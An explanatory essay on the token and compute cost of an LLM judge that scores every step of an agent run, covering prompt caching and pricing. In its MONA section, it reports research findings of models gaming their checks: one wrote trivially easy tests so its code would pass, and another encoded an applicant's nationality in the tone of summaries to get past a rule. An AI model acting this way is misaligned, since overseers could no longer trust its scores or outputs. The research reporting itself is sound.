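# The cost of re-reading an agent's history to judge every step

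## Why judging every step gets expensive as a run grows

A language model is a program that reads text and writes a continuation of it. An agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly acting and reading the result. A coding agent, for example, searches a folder, reads the list of files that comes back, opens one of them, and continues until it has fixed the bug or given up. A step is one action and its result. The action usually consists of some written reasoning and a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a program, open a file or search the web. The trajectory is the full ordered record of an agent's steps on one task, and a step's history is the part of the trajectory before that step.

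A step judge is a language model that scores or approves a single step of an agent. Its output, the verdict, can be a score, a label or a yes or no, with or without reasons. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had their judges write a short critique of each step and then label the step as faulty or sound. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a judge for data-analysis agents that gives each step 1, 0.5 or 0. A step gets 0.5 if it contains a mistake the agent can still recover from, such as a wrong file path.

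Judging every step gets expensive because of how much the judge has to read. To judge step 150, it generally needs to read the 149 steps before it. If it starts from nothing each time, it reads the opening of a 200-step run 200 times, and its total reading grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

### What verdicts on single steps are for

Checking an agent's result after it finishes is cheaper than judging every step. People who judge every step usually want something that a final check cannot give them.

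A judge can help choose among an agent's candidate actions, or among several complete runs, by scoring each one. Qiu and colleagues tested this on DABStep, a benchmark of data-analysis questions, with a small judge and a much larger agent. The run the judge picked was right 37.1% of the time when it chose from 4 runs and 40.9% when it chose from 16. Taking the most common answer without a judge gave 34.7% and 38.0%, so the judge raised accuracy by between two and three percentage points.

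If an agent can delete a database or send a payment, preventing harm requires a verdict before the action runs. Judging a step during the run, before later steps exist, is called online judging. Pisupati and colleagues gave their judges what the agent had in front of it at each step and nothing from later steps, so that their data would suit judges used as guardrails.

When a run fails, a developer needs to find the step that caused the failure to know which part of the system to repair. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures of systems built from language-model agents and had three experts mark the earliest step that caused each task to fail. This took the experts about 84 hours in total. A reliable step judge would do this work instead.

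The most developed argument for judging every step comes from training. Reinforcement learning makes actions that lead to high reward more likely. Ordinarily, an action gets credit for all the rewards that come later in the run, so an agent can learn plans whose early steps lead to reward many steps later. Some of those plans are reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores well but that the designer would reject if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, proposes removing the credit for later rewards. Training credits an action $a$ in situation $s$ only with $r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$, where $r^I$ is the action's immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects of the rest of the task. Only the overseer's approval then accounts for later steps, so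 the agent has no incentive to learn a long plan that the overseer cannot follow.

In one of the experiments, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, and its code did well on those but badly on a separate set of good tests. Under MONA, with the same rewards at each step, the measured score was lower but the score on the good tests was higher.

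A MONA overseer needs a step's history but must not see its consequences. Farquhar and colleagues also tried replacing the overseer's opinion with a trial, in which a frozen model finished the task and the result served as the approval. The agent had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, and it learned to encode the nationality in the tone of its summaries. A judge cannot read the finished trajectory once and give all the verdicts together, because it would see what followed each step.

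MONA provides little evidence about cost. According to the paper, current systems probably do not need the method, and the experiments with language models had two steps per run. Applying the method to a run of 200 steps would require 200 approvals.

### Why the history has to come along

Pisupati and colleagues give an example of what their judges receive. A customer of an online shop wants to exchange two items from a recent order. The agent looks up the account by name and postcode and gets back an account name. Its next step is to request the details of order #W2378156.

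The request itself has no faults, since the tool exists and the order number has the right form, but whether it is the right request depends on earlier text in the conversation. If the customer named that order, the step is sound. If the number appears nowhere before this step, the agent probably invented it. If the agent fetched the same order ten steps ago, the step is a waste, which also counts as an error under the judges' instructions. A more capable judge would do no better without the earlier text. No one can know in advance which earlier step will matter, so the safe default is to send them all.

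### Counting the tokens

Models read and write text in tokens, units of about a short word, and providers bill by the token. A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the prompt, its input text, must contain everything that should bear on the answer. An agent runs inside a harness, the program that carries out its tool calls and then calls the model again. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, describe how the harness sends the whole accumulated record at every step. If a judge is also sent the whole record at every step, that reading is billed a second time.

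Suppose that a run has $n$ steps of $L$ tokens each, and that the judge's instructions and the description of the task take $C$ tokens. At step $k$ the prompt holds the instructions and the first $k$ steps, which makes $C + kL$ tokens. Over the whole run the judge reads

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}(C + kL) \;=\; nC + L\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. Reading the same record once from beginning to end takes $C + nL$. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) derives the same quadratic term for any conversation that re-sends its history at every turn, and Zhang and colleagues arrive at the same sum for a judge that walks through a failure log.

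In a run of $n$ steps, the judge reads the first step $n$ times, the second $n-1$ times and the last once, for an average of $(n+1)/2$ times per step. The quadratic term arises because each added step also makes the judge read every earlier step once more.

Suppose a run has 200 steps of 1,500 tokens each, with 2,000 tokens of instructions and task and a 100-token verdict on each step (the 200-step example). Re-reading the history to judge every step takes 30.55 million tokens of reading, of which 400,000 are instructions and task and 30.15 million are steps. Reading the same material once takes 302,000 tokens, so re-reading takes about 101 times as many. The prompt grows from 3,500 tokens at the first step to 302,000 at the last. The verdicts total 20,000 tokens.

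| Steps in the run | Tokens read, whole history at every step | Tokens read, one reading | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 102,500 | 17,000 | 6 |
| 50 | 2.01 million | 77,000 | 26 |
| 100 | 7.78 million | 152,000 | 51 |
| 200 | 30.55 million | 302,000 | 101 |
| 400 | 121.1 million | 602,000 | 201 |

Reading the whole record once gives a lower bound for comparison, but it doesn't produce the same kind of judgment. A judge that sees the finished record in one prompt knows what happened after each step. An online judge can't know this, and a MONA overseer must not.

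The sizes in the example are realistic, though on the long side. Park and colleagues analysed two public collections of real coding-agent sessions. Sessions averaged 99,000 tokens over 84 steps in one collection and 140,000 tokens over 87 steps in the other, or roughly 1,200 and 1,600 tokens a step, including any instructions that opened the session. Some records are much longer. *Heterogeneous LLM Serving with General-Purpose Processing-Near-Memory for Retrieval-Based Sparse Attention* (2026) reports prompt lengths from three sets of real agent traffic. The median was between 83,000 and 149,000 tokens, the 99th percentile between 198,000 and 791,000, and the maximum about a million.

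Benchmark runs are a poor guide to the cost of judging every step because they are short. In Park and colleagues' tests on four benchmarks, the average run had 8 to 72 steps, depending on the model and the benchmark. With the example's figures, a judge that re-reads the whole history at every step takes in 355,000 tokens over a 20-step run, which few developers would notice. Over a 200-step run, it takes in 86 times as many.

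### Prefill, decoding and the key-value cache

The token count measures how much text goes in. Every proposal to reduce the computation needed for judging depends on how the computer processes that text.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer contains an operation called attention. For every token, the layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens up to that point and uses the resulting scores to mix their values. This lets a word late in the prompt pick up information from a word near the beginning. Tokens don't attend to later ones, so adding text at the end doesn't change the keys and values of earlier tokens, and the model can store them in a key-value cache. As *All About Transformer Inference* explains, the model then doesn't have to process the earlier tokens again each time it writes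 a new one.

A call runs in two phases. During prefill, the model reads the whole prompt in one pass and fills the cache with the keys and values of every token. During decoding, it writes its answer one token at a time, reading the cache for each new token and adding that token's key and value. According to *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026), prefill is typically limited by how fast the processor can calculate, and a single long prompt can fully occupy the processor. Decoding is typically limited by memory, because the processor repeatedly fetches the model and the cache and does comparatively little arithmetic with them.

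With no cache at all, the model would have to process the entire prompt again for each token of its answer, so a 100-token verdict would mean processing the prompt about a hundred times. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) says the work for each such token, in each layer, grows with the square of the text's length. Practical systems use a cache within each call. For a step judge, "uncached" means that the serving system discards this cache when the call ends, so the next call starts prefill again from the first token. The figure of 30.55 million tokens describes that situation.

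Step judging is nearly all prefill. In the 200-step example, the average prompt has 152,750 tokens and the verdict has 100, a ratio of about 1,500 to 1. Agents themselves can show a similar imbalance. *TokenCast* (2026) describes an agent that worked out its answer to a question about a long document in its first call but failed to save it because the file already existed. The agent needed five more calls to replace a placeholder and check the result. Each call had roughly 130,000 input tokens, and input made up 99.7% of the total.

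A judge that reasons at length before it answers, using 2,000 tokens per verdict, would write 400,000 tokens over the 200 steps. That is more than the length of the record it is judging, but still small beside the 30.55 million tokens it reads. If a method cut the reading to a few hundred thousand tokens, the writing would be a large part of the total.

### A square for tokens, a cube for attention

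Some of the computation in each layer handles tokens one by one and grows in proportion to their number. Attention compares tokens in pairs. According to *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026), its computation is proportional to the number of query tokens multiplied by the number of tokens they are compared with. In prefill those are the same tokens, so a prompt of $P$ tokens needs about $P^2/2$ comparisons, and *AgentServe* (2026) accordingly describes prefill as quadratic in complexity.

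A judge without a cache between calls repeats that work on a longer prompt at every step. Adding up the squares gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(C+kL)^2 \;\approx\; \frac{L^2 n^3}{6}$$

when the instructions are short beside the history. So there are two growth laws. The tokens that the judge reads grow with the square of the number of steps, and the attention work grows with the cube. Going from 200 steps to 400 multiplies the tokens by about four and the attention work by nearly eight.

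In the 200-step example, judging every step takes about 3.1 trillion comparisons in every attention unit of every layer, while one reading of the full 302,000 tokens takes about 46 billion. The ratio is 68, compared with 101 for tokens. The attention ratio is smaller, even though total attention grows with the cube of the run's length and total tokens with the square, because attention in a single pass over a long record already grows with the square. Re-reading raises the exponent by one in both cases, multiplying tokens by about $n/2$ and attention by about $n/3$.

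Which of the two laws matters depends on how the judge is paid for and how long the prompts are. If a customer pays for model calls by the token, the bill grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, although providers discount cached text. *Agentic Context Management* focuses on the square for this reason. For someone who runs the judge on their own machines, computing time follows a mixture of the square and the cube. *Observation, Not Prediction* (2026) finds that prefill time is close to linear in prompt length as long as the token-by-token work dominates. Once prompts reach tens of thousands of tokens, attention becomes significant and a quadratic curve fits the measured times substantially better. The 200-step example passes 30,000 tokens at its 19th step, so for most of the run its prefill times would lie between the two laws, moving towards the cube as the run went on.

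Splitting text into tokens adds a smaller amount of work that also grows with the square of the run's length, and a cache does not remove it. Ordinary serving software tokenizes the whole prompt before the model can process it, or even check whether a cache covers it. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) points out that each turn of an agent repeats this work on the CPU for the entire record, however little of the text is new.

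### Where the formula gives the wrong number

The derivation assumed equal steps, but real steps vary widely in size. *TokTier* (2026) measured how much text each call adds in interactive agent sessions. The median was about 1,400 characters, while the 90th percentile ranged from 9,000 to 14,000. In one of the public collections that Park and colleagues also used, the median step added 857 tokens to an existing 126,180, while the average step added closer to 1,200. The total depends on the average, so a budget based on the median step will be too low.

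When the lengths differ, so does the weight of each step. If step $j$ has $l_j$ tokens, the judge reads it once when it is new and once more at every later step, and the total becomes

$$nC + \sum_{j=1}^{n}(n-j+1)\,l_j .$$

If an agent opens a file of 50,000 tokens at step 5 of 200, the judge reads that file 196 times, for 9.8 million tokens. If the agent opens it at step 195, the judge reads it six times, for 300,000 tokens. The original formula still holds on average if a step's length is unrelated to its position in the run. When an agent does a lot of reading early in a run, the judge reads more tokens than the formula gives.

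The amount a judge reads also depends on what fills each step. *Agent-Omit* (2026) broke down the tokens of a small model on a simulated shopping site and found that 45.1% were in the agent's reasoning, 52.2% in the results that came back and only 2.7% in the actions. A judge that skipped the reasoning in such a run would read a little over half as much. The total would still grow quadratically, because cutting $L$ reduces only the constant that multiplies $n^2$.

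Early stopping makes a bigger difference. A judge that only has to find the first error can stop once it finds one. Stopping at step 50 of the 200-step example uses 2.01 million tokens, under 7% of the 30.55 million needed to judge the full run. If the first error were equally likely to fall at any step, the average would be about a third of the full amount, but it would still grow with the square of the number of steps. Early stopping saves nothing on runs with no error, or when the judge has to approve every action or supply a reward for each one.

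The total stops growing with the square of the number of steps once something caps the prompt. Every model has a context window, a hard limit on the tokens it can process in one call, and *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) adds that the length a model can use effectively is often much smaller. Once each prompt has reached a fixed size $W$, every further step uses $W$ tokens and the total grows linearly. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, the example reaches the cap at step 84 and the total falls only to 20.4 million. A much lower cap saves far more. *Agentic Context Management* takes turns of 500 tokens and a budget of 4,000, and at 200 turns the uncapped conversation has used about 13 times as many tokens as the capped one. But the judge then works without most of the history, which may include the line that shows whether the order number was right.

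### What multiplies the bill

The figures so far assume one verdict per step, on one criterion, for one run. Any of these three numbers can increase, and each multiplies the total.

If an agent proposes four candidate actions at every step and the judge scores each in a separate call, the 200-step example takes 122.2 million tokens. Choosing among complete runs does not save tokens. The largest sets in Qiu and colleagues' experiments held 16 runs. Judging 16 runs of the example's length to choose one would take 489 million tokens.

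Using a separate judge for each criterion also multiplies the reading. The prompt that Pisupati and colleagues wrote covers four kinds of error: giving the user wrong information, faulty reasoning, misusing tools and failing to retrieve information. Giving each kind its own specialised judge would quadruple the reading for every step.

A judge can also be an agent itself. Qiu and colleagues built one that runs code to check whether a step achieved its claimed result, since a program can run without errors and still produce a wrong chart. This judge averaged 2.57 turns and about 21,500 tokens per verdict, compared with about 7,100 tokens for a judge that answered in a single turn. It also keeps its earlier scores and reasons in the prompt for consistency. In the 200-step example, including the earlier 100-token verdicts would add just under 2 million tokens. Pisupati and colleagues avoid these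 extra tokens by having their judges evaluate every step independently.

Step size is also a choice. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and warn that a more capable agent may need shorter steps because it can do more damage within each one. Halving every step in the example leaves the record at 302,000 tokens but gives 400 steps of 750 tokens each, which raises the re-reading from 30.55 million tokens to 60.95 million. For a record of fixed length, the amount of re-reading is nearly proportional to the number of verdicts.

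Training increases the judge's reading the most, because it needs many runs. Qiu and colleagues had the agent attempt each task four times in their reinforcement-learning experiments and mixed the average of its step scores into the reward. If each run were as long as the 200-step example, the judge would read about 122 billion tokens in one pass over a thousand tasks, compared with 1.2 billion if it read every run once.

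## The case for re-reading everything from a cache

Since any earlier step may turn out to matter, one way to reduce computation is to keep sending the judge the whole record but avoid reprocessing the earlier steps. Each prompt repeats the previous one and adds a step, so the serving system can keep the key-value cache from the last call and run prefill only on the new text.

The main argument for using a cache is that it doesn't change the judge's input. The stored keys and values are the ones the model would otherwise compute again, so the judge should give the same verdict with or without a cache. Unlike a developer who shortens the history, one who uses a cache doesn't have to find out how often a lost line, such as the one in which the customer named order #W2378156, leads to a wrong verdict. At common prices, a cache also makes judging the 200-step example about nine times cheaper.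 But the bill still grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, which is the main argument against relying on a cache alone.

### Why the match must start at the first token

Prefix reuse means using the key-value cache for the opening part of a prompt when that part exactly matches the start of an earlier prompt. The serving system compares each new prompt with stored prompts from the first token, loads the keys and values for the longest matching stretch, and processes only the text that follows. At step 150 of the example, the judge's prompt has 227,000 tokens, and 225,500 of them were already in the prompt at step 149, so the model has to process only the remaining 1,500.

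The match has to start at the first token because each layer of the model builds on the one before. In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token itself and its position. Attention then mixes in information from earlier tokens, and the second layer computes its keys and values from the result. From that layer on, a token's keys and values depend on all the text before it. If one token near the start changes, the stored keys and values for every later token are wrong, even where the text is identical. Inserting or deleting a token also shifts the position of everything after it. The system therefore can't reuse its work on an unchanged file if something above the file has changed. Anthropic states in its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code that there is no caching by file or by segment.

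Serving programs store the cache in blocks. Kwon and colleagues introduced this method, PagedAttention, in 2023 with the serving program vLLM. Earlier systems typically reserved one continuous stretch of memory for each request, long enough for the longest text it might reach, and much of that memory stayed empty. PagedAttention divides the cache into small blocks that can sit anywhere in memory and records their order in a table. Two requests with the same opening can then share blocks. To find matches, vLLM labels each full block with a short code computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's code, so two blocks' codes match only if their tokens and all the text before them match.

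SGLang, another serving program, followed with RadixAttention, which arranges stored prompts in a tree. Prompts with the same opening share a trunk and branch off where they first differ. When memory runs short, SGLang removes the least recently used branches. A step judge's prompts form one trunk that grows with every step, plus a short side branch for each question and verdict.

### A prompt laid out for the cache

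Prefix reuse helps a judge only if each prompt begins with the same text as the previous one. The fixed instructions and task description therefore come first, followed by the steps in order. The program that builds the prompt can add steps to the end of the history, but it must not edit, reorder or remove old ones. It puts the question, such as a request to score the latest step, after the history and leaves the verdict out of the next prompt.

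Leaving the questions and verdicts in would preserve the match, because the prompt would still only grow at the end. But the history would get longer, and a judge that reasons for 2,000 tokens before each verdict would add more text per step than the agent does. The judge would also read its own earlier mistakes. Qiu and colleagues accepted these drawbacks for consistency.

Small oversights can undo the layout. A developer of PrivateGPT, a program for asking questions about private documents, put the current time at the top of the prompt, precise to a fraction of a second, so no two prompts began the same way and the model had to process everything again on every call. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and analyses 120 other caching defects that developers had fixed in ten popular open-source agents. In 41 of them, the opening of the agent's own prompt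 changed between calls. Some agents inserted a timestamp or a random identifier, and others wrote out the same data in a different order each time. One agent, OpenClaw, removed old images from the history after three turns, which forced the model to process the conversation again.

Of the 120 defects, 108 produced no error message. The agents kept working, but with higher bills and longer waits. *Silent and Costly* includes only defects that someone noticed and fixed, so it can't show how common they are. But a judge's prompt can introduce them in many ways. For example, a heading above the history that gives the number of steps so far would change with every call, so the history below it couldn't be read from the cache. Developers can check for this because providers report with each response how many tokens came from the cache.

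The stored stretch also has to end where the history ends, before the question. If the system stores the question too, the next prompt won't match the stored entry, because it has a new step where the question was. In *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes*, a user of OpenAI's developer forum reported that requests with a long identical opening and a different final message never got a cache hit, and that the system stored the whole prompt again each time. OpenAI's guide to prompt caching suggests a likely cause. From GPT-5.6 on, the system by default stores everything through the end of the latest message.

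The remedy is to set the cache marks by hand, one at the end of the newest step and one at the end of the previous step, and to leave the question outside the cached text. OpenAI then charges the ordinary input price for the question. Storing a token on these models costs 1.25 times the input price, so a judge that stored its whole prompt at every step and never got a cache hit would cost 25% more than one with no cache.

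### What the cache removes and what it leaves

With a cache, each token of the record passes only once through the feed-forward parts of the model's layers, which handle every token separately. In the 200-step example, these parts process 302,000 tokens instead of 30.55 million, and their work grows linearly with the number of steps.

Attention also gets much cheaper. At step $k$, only the $L$ new tokens have to look back over the prompt, and the comparisons over the run come to

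$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} L\,(C+kL) \;\approx\; \frac{L^2 n^2}{2}$$

when the instructions are short. Attention work therefore grows with the square of the number of steps instead of the cube. In the example, it falls from about 3.1 trillion comparisons to 46 billion in each attention unit, which is what a single reading of the finished record takes. The verdicts add about 3 billion, because each of their 20,000 tokens also looks back over the whole prompt.

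The cache removes almost all of the repeated computation, so someone who runs the judge on their own machines saves most of that processor time. Customers of a provider save less, because providers charge for every stored token each time a request uses it. Those charges follow the same quadratic sum as before, at a lower rate per token. They reflect some real work, since the server has to hold the cache between calls, may have to move it back into the processor's memory, and has to read it again for each token of the verdict.

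### The price of the 200-step example

A cache write is the billed operation of storing newly read text, and a cache read is the billed operation of using it again. The rates in Anthropic's *Prompt caching* are 1.25 times the ordinary input price for a write that lasts five minutes and, on most models, 0.1 times the input price for a read. If one unit is the price of one ordinary input token, and the short question is left out, judging a run costs

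$$1.25\,(C+nL) \;+\; 0.1\left[(n-1)\,C + L\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\right]$$

units. In the 200-step example, the judge writes 302,000 tokens for 377,500 units and reads 30.25 million tokens for 3.02 million units. The total of 3.40 million is about nine times less than the 30.55 million units for judging without a cache, and reads make up 89% of it. On Claude Opus 5, which costs $5 per million input tokens, the price of judging the run falls from $152.75 to $17.01. The verdicts add 50 cents in both cases.

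The saving on a step depends on how often the judge reads it again. The first step of the run costs 21.15 units per token with the cache, instead of 200 without it. The last step costs 1.25 units instead of 1, because the judge stores it and never uses it again. At these rates, the saving approaches a factor of ten as the run gets longer, but can't exceed it. Going from 200 steps to 400 nearly quadruples the cached price, to 12.8 million units.

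The price of reading cached tokens has fallen a lot. When OpenAI introduced prompt caching for GPT-4o and o1-preview, a cached token cost half the normal price. In October 2025, Anthropic charged a tenth of the normal price on all its models. Both companies now charge less than a tenth on some of their newest models.

| Price of a read, relative to input | Where it applies | Judging the example, million units | Saving compared with no cache |
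|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | OpenAI at launch, with writes at the ordinary price | 15.43 | 2 times |
| 0.1 | Most Claude models, and most GPT models since GPT-5.6 | 3.40 | 9 times |
| 0.05 | Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra and three other recent GPT models | 1.89 | 16 times |
| 0.025 | Claude Fable and Mythos, versions 5.1 and 5.2 | 1.13 | 27 times |

The cost of a judge also depends on the model's input price, so a lower read rate doesn't always make it cheaper. Judging the example costs $9.07 on Claude Fable 5.2, which has the lowest read rate, and $3.78 on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

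Some price lists also charge more for long prompts, and a judge that re-reads everything will reach the higher price. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and $0.50 for longer ones, and its cache prices rise in the same proportion. The example passes 100,000 tokens at step 66, so judging the run costs $1.52 instead of the $0.34 it would cost at the lower price. Alderson notes in *Watch out for cache read costs* that OpenAI doubles the input price of the entire call on GPT-5.6 Sol once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens. In the example, this affects only the last 20 steps but adds 18% to the total.

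A cache makes it cheaper to ask several questions about each step. Four separate calls per step, one for each kind of error in Pisupati and colleagues' prompt, would take 122.2 million tokens without a cache. With cache reads priced at 0.1 units per token, they cost 12.6 million units, because the second, third and fourth calls read the entire prompt from the cache. Those three calls must wait until the response to the first begins, because Anthropic's system doesn't store the prompt until then. When Claude Code starts several agents with the same opening text, it delays all but the first by up to five seconds by default.

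### Slow steps and expired caches

Caches expire, and Anthropic's last five minutes by default. Each request that uses the cache restarts the clock at no extra charge. The clock starts when the request does, so the time the model spends writing its answer counts toward the five minutes.

The gap between two calls to an online judge is at least as long as the agent's step. If the agent runs a test suite for ten minutes or waits for a person to reply, the judge's cache expires and the next call has to write the whole history to the cache again. In the example, one expiry at step 150 adds 259,000 units, or about 8% of the price of the whole run. Ten expiries spread evenly over the run would raise the total by half, to 5.15 million units. If the cache expired before every call, the judge would cost 38.2 million units, more than with no cache.

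A longer cache lifetime solves most of this cheaply. Anthropic charges twice the input price for a write that lasts an hour, which adds 226,500 units to the example. An average expiry costs about 175,000 units, so the longer lifetime saves money if it prevents two expiries. Writes are a small part of a long run's bill, so a higher write price makes little difference. On GPT-5.6 and later, OpenAI offers a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes at 1.25 times the input price or 12 hours at 2.5 times. A developer can also keep a cache alive by sending a short request every few minutes. Each request costs about a tenth of the history's input price, so eleven requests cost less than writing the history again.

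Google charges for cache storage by the hour. On Gemini 3.7 Flash, cached tokens cost a tenth of the input price, plus $0.50 per million stored tokens per hour until the end of 2026 and $1.00 after that. If the example took 30 seconds per step, storage at the 2026 price would cost about 13 cents, compared with $2.27 for the reads. At ten minutes per step, storage would cost $2.55. Google Cloud's price list for the Gemini 4 models also includes a charge for cache writes starting January 12, 2027.

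On a developer's own machines, caches disappear when memory runs short. In a blog post about the cost of coding agents, Li explains that a server keeps busy by giving memory to other requests while an agent waits for a tool. By the time the agent resumes, its cache may be gone from the processor's memory and the agent has to queue. A judge that waits for the agent's next step faces the same problem. Li describes a scheduling method, Continuum, that keeps the caches of programs likely to resume soon. In tests on coding and tool-use tasks, it improved serving by up to 3.66 times compared with a simpler way of moving caches out of the processor's memory.

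### Measurements from agents

There are several published measurements of how caching affects the bill, all from agents rather than judges. An agent's prompts grow the same way a judge's do. Agents usually write more than a judge that gives 100-token verdicts, so reads should make up at least as large a share of that judge's bill as of an agent's.

The company exe.dev, which develops the coding agent Shelley, broke down the $12.93 cost of an ordinary conversation in which Shelley added a feature to a program. Cache reads made up half the cost at 27,500 tokens of context and 87% at the end. The example is similar: at step 13, with 20,000 tokens of history, reading old text starts to cost the judge more than storing new text.

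The company also sampled 250 conversations at random and found that their costs varied widely, even among those that reached 100,000 tokens. The number of calls explained much of the difference. The cost of cache reads grows with the length of the text multiplied by the number of calls, so reading a large file in one call costs less than reading it in five. A judge that runs at every step can't save money this way, because it makes one call per step no matter how little the step contains.

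*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports the largest of these measurements, which covers one developer's use of Claude Code over 28 days on a company's production code. The agent made 31,901 requests averaging about 480,000 input tokens each, and 99.3% of those tokens came from the cache. Caching reduced the cost by 88.6%. In the 200-step example, these figures are 99.0% and 88.9%, so the example's assumption of a nearly perfect cache is realistic for at least one heavy user.

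The token counts that Peng and colleagues report come to $8,785 at the listed prices. Cache reads account for $7,601 of this, or 86.5%, and the agent's own writing for 5.7%. So even with a nearly perfect cache, most of the money went on text the model had already processed.

Other hit rates are lower. In Li's test of Claude Code on 30 coding tasks, 96.3% of the input came from the cache. The share was 86.4% in the second half of the study by Peng and colleagues, when the developer used a different agent with a model on the company's own machines. These differences matter because a token that misses the cache costs 12.5 times as much as one that hits it. If 95% of the judge's input in the 200-step example came from the cache and the system had to write the rest to the cache, judging the run would cost 4.8 million units. At 86.4%, it would cost 7.8 million, more than twice the 3.40 million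 of the ideal case.

Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, ran a more controlled test, but it is less relevant to judges. In over 500 sessions, agents running on four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google searched the web to answer research questions. The best caching strategy for each model cut costs by 41% to 80%. Storing only the instructions saved about as much as storing the whole conversation, and the paper recommends storing only text that stays the same across sessions.

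This advice fits their set-up, in which the instructions took 10,000 tokens, more than the rest of the conversation. It would be a mistake for a step judge on long runs. In the 200-step example, the instructions and task take 2,000 tokens and the history grows to 300,000, so storing only the instructions would save about 1%.

Lumer and colleagues also measured how long the models took to begin answering, which matters if an agent has to wait for approval before it acts. The best strategy cut this delay by 6% to 31%, but storing the whole conversation on GPT-4o made it about 9% longer. They suspect that the work of storing search results cancelled out the gain. A judge with 200,000 tokens of history has far more prefill to skip than these agents had, so caching would probably save it more time.

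### When the record outgrows the window

A cache doesn't make the context window larger. At the example's step size, a 200,000-token window fills after 132 steps and a million-token window after 665. Cost may become a problem before the larger window fills, since judging 665 steps from a cache costs 34.5 million units, ten times as much as judging 200. A model may also use a very long record less well than a short one, and caching doesn't change that.

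Dropping the oldest step whenever a new one arrives works badly with prefix reuse. The history then begins with a different step in every prompt, so only the instructions match the cache and the model must process the rest again. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, each step would cost about 128,000 units, compared with about 14,500 for the same amount of text read from the cache.

Dropping old steps in batches avoids most of these cache rebuilds. When a request would exceed the limit on images, Claude Code removes a batch of the oldest ones, which causes one slow request instead of a series of them. A judge that dropped 40 steps at a time would rebuild its cache only once every 40 steps. Replacing old steps with a summary also breaks the cache match each time, but it makes the history much shorter. Whether summaries are cheaper overall depends on the length of the run.

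### Read prices and the cost of storage

People who favour the full record can argue that the remaining quadratic cost is mostly a pricing decision. Alderson makes this case with a hypothetical 100-turn agent session on Claude Opus 5, in which cache reads cost $16.31, or 76% of the total. He assumes that each turn takes two minutes and each stored token takes up 30 kilobytes, so the provider holds about 10 gigabytes for a little over three hours. The customer therefore pays around 50 cents per gigabyte per hour, while the cloud provider AWS rents out memory for well under a cent. Alderson concludes that cache reads are almost certainly very profitable and expects competition to bring the price down.

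The comparison shows that storage can't account for the price, but it leaves out other costs. Alderson mentions the expensive networking that providers need to get a cache to the right machine in time. The processor also has to fetch the whole cache for every token of the verdict, and at 30 kilobytes per token, the cache for an average prompt in the 200-step example is about 4.6 gigabytes. The true cost of a read is probably well below the current price and well above the rent for the memory.

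The Chinese developer DeepSeek has both lowered and raised its prices. It once charged $0.003625 per million cached tokens for its V4-Pro model and 120 times as much, $0.435, for tokens that missed the cache. At that price, the reads in the 200-step example would have cost 11 cents. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* now lists cached tokens at $0.022 per million, or $0.044 at peak times, so the same reads cost 67 cents or $1.33. This is still cheap, but anyone who had budgeted around the old price would now pay six to twelve times as much.

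If reads were free, judging the example would cost 377,500 units, and the cost would grow linearly with the number of steps. At any read price above zero, reads will make up most of the cost if the run is long enough, and a lower price only delays this. When a read costs 0.1 of the input price, the read charge for a step overtakes the write charge once the history is 12.5 times as long as the new step. When a read costs 0.025 of the input price, the history has to be 50 times as long.

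### Models that store less or look at less

Recent changes to attention reduce what a provider has to store and process. Alderson reports that two methods from DeepSeek, Compressed Sparse Attention and Heavily Compressed Attention, fit the cache for a million tokens into about 5 gigabytes. The full record of the 200-step example would then take about 1.5 gigabytes, compared with 9 gigabytes at his estimate of 30 kilobytes per token. A provider can move a cache that small to a solid-state drive while the agent works and load it again quickly when the judge needs it, which makes longer cache lifetimes cheaper to offer.

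Kimi Linear, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2025, saves memory in a different way. In three out of every four layers, the model keeps a fixed-size block of numbers, which it updates as it reads, instead of storing keys and values for each token. To reuse a prefix, the server has to save a copy of the block at the exact point where the next prompt will continue. For a judge, this is the end of the newest step, before the question, because the server can't remove the question from the block afterwards.

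Sparse attention reduces the number of comparisons. In DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, a small component that needs little compute scores all the earlier tokens for each new one, and full attention then covers only the 2,048 with the highest scores. In the 200-step example, this would reduce the comparisons in full attention from 46 billion to about 0.6 billion, although the scoring component still has to process the whole record. The server also has to keep the entire cache, because any token might be among the 2,048 for the next token.

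Customers benefit from these methods only if providers pass the savings on in their prices. Sparse attention also weakens the argument that a cached judge sees everything. With sparse attention, the judge receives the complete record but uses only a small part of it for each token. If that part leaves out the line where the customer named the order, the judge may do no better than one that never received the line.

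## The case for reading each step only once

Even with a cache, most of the cost of judging every step in a long run comes from text that the model has already processed. Since an agent's record only grows at the end, a judge could in principle read each step once and keep the result. The total amount it reads would then grow linearly with the number of steps.

There are three main ways to try reading each step only once. The developer can keep one conversation with the judge open for the whole run. A specially trained model can read the record in one pass and give a number at the end of every step. The developer can also wait until the run is over and ask for all the verdicts in one request. The open conversation saves less than it appears to, and the request at the end lets the judge see what happened after each step before judging it.

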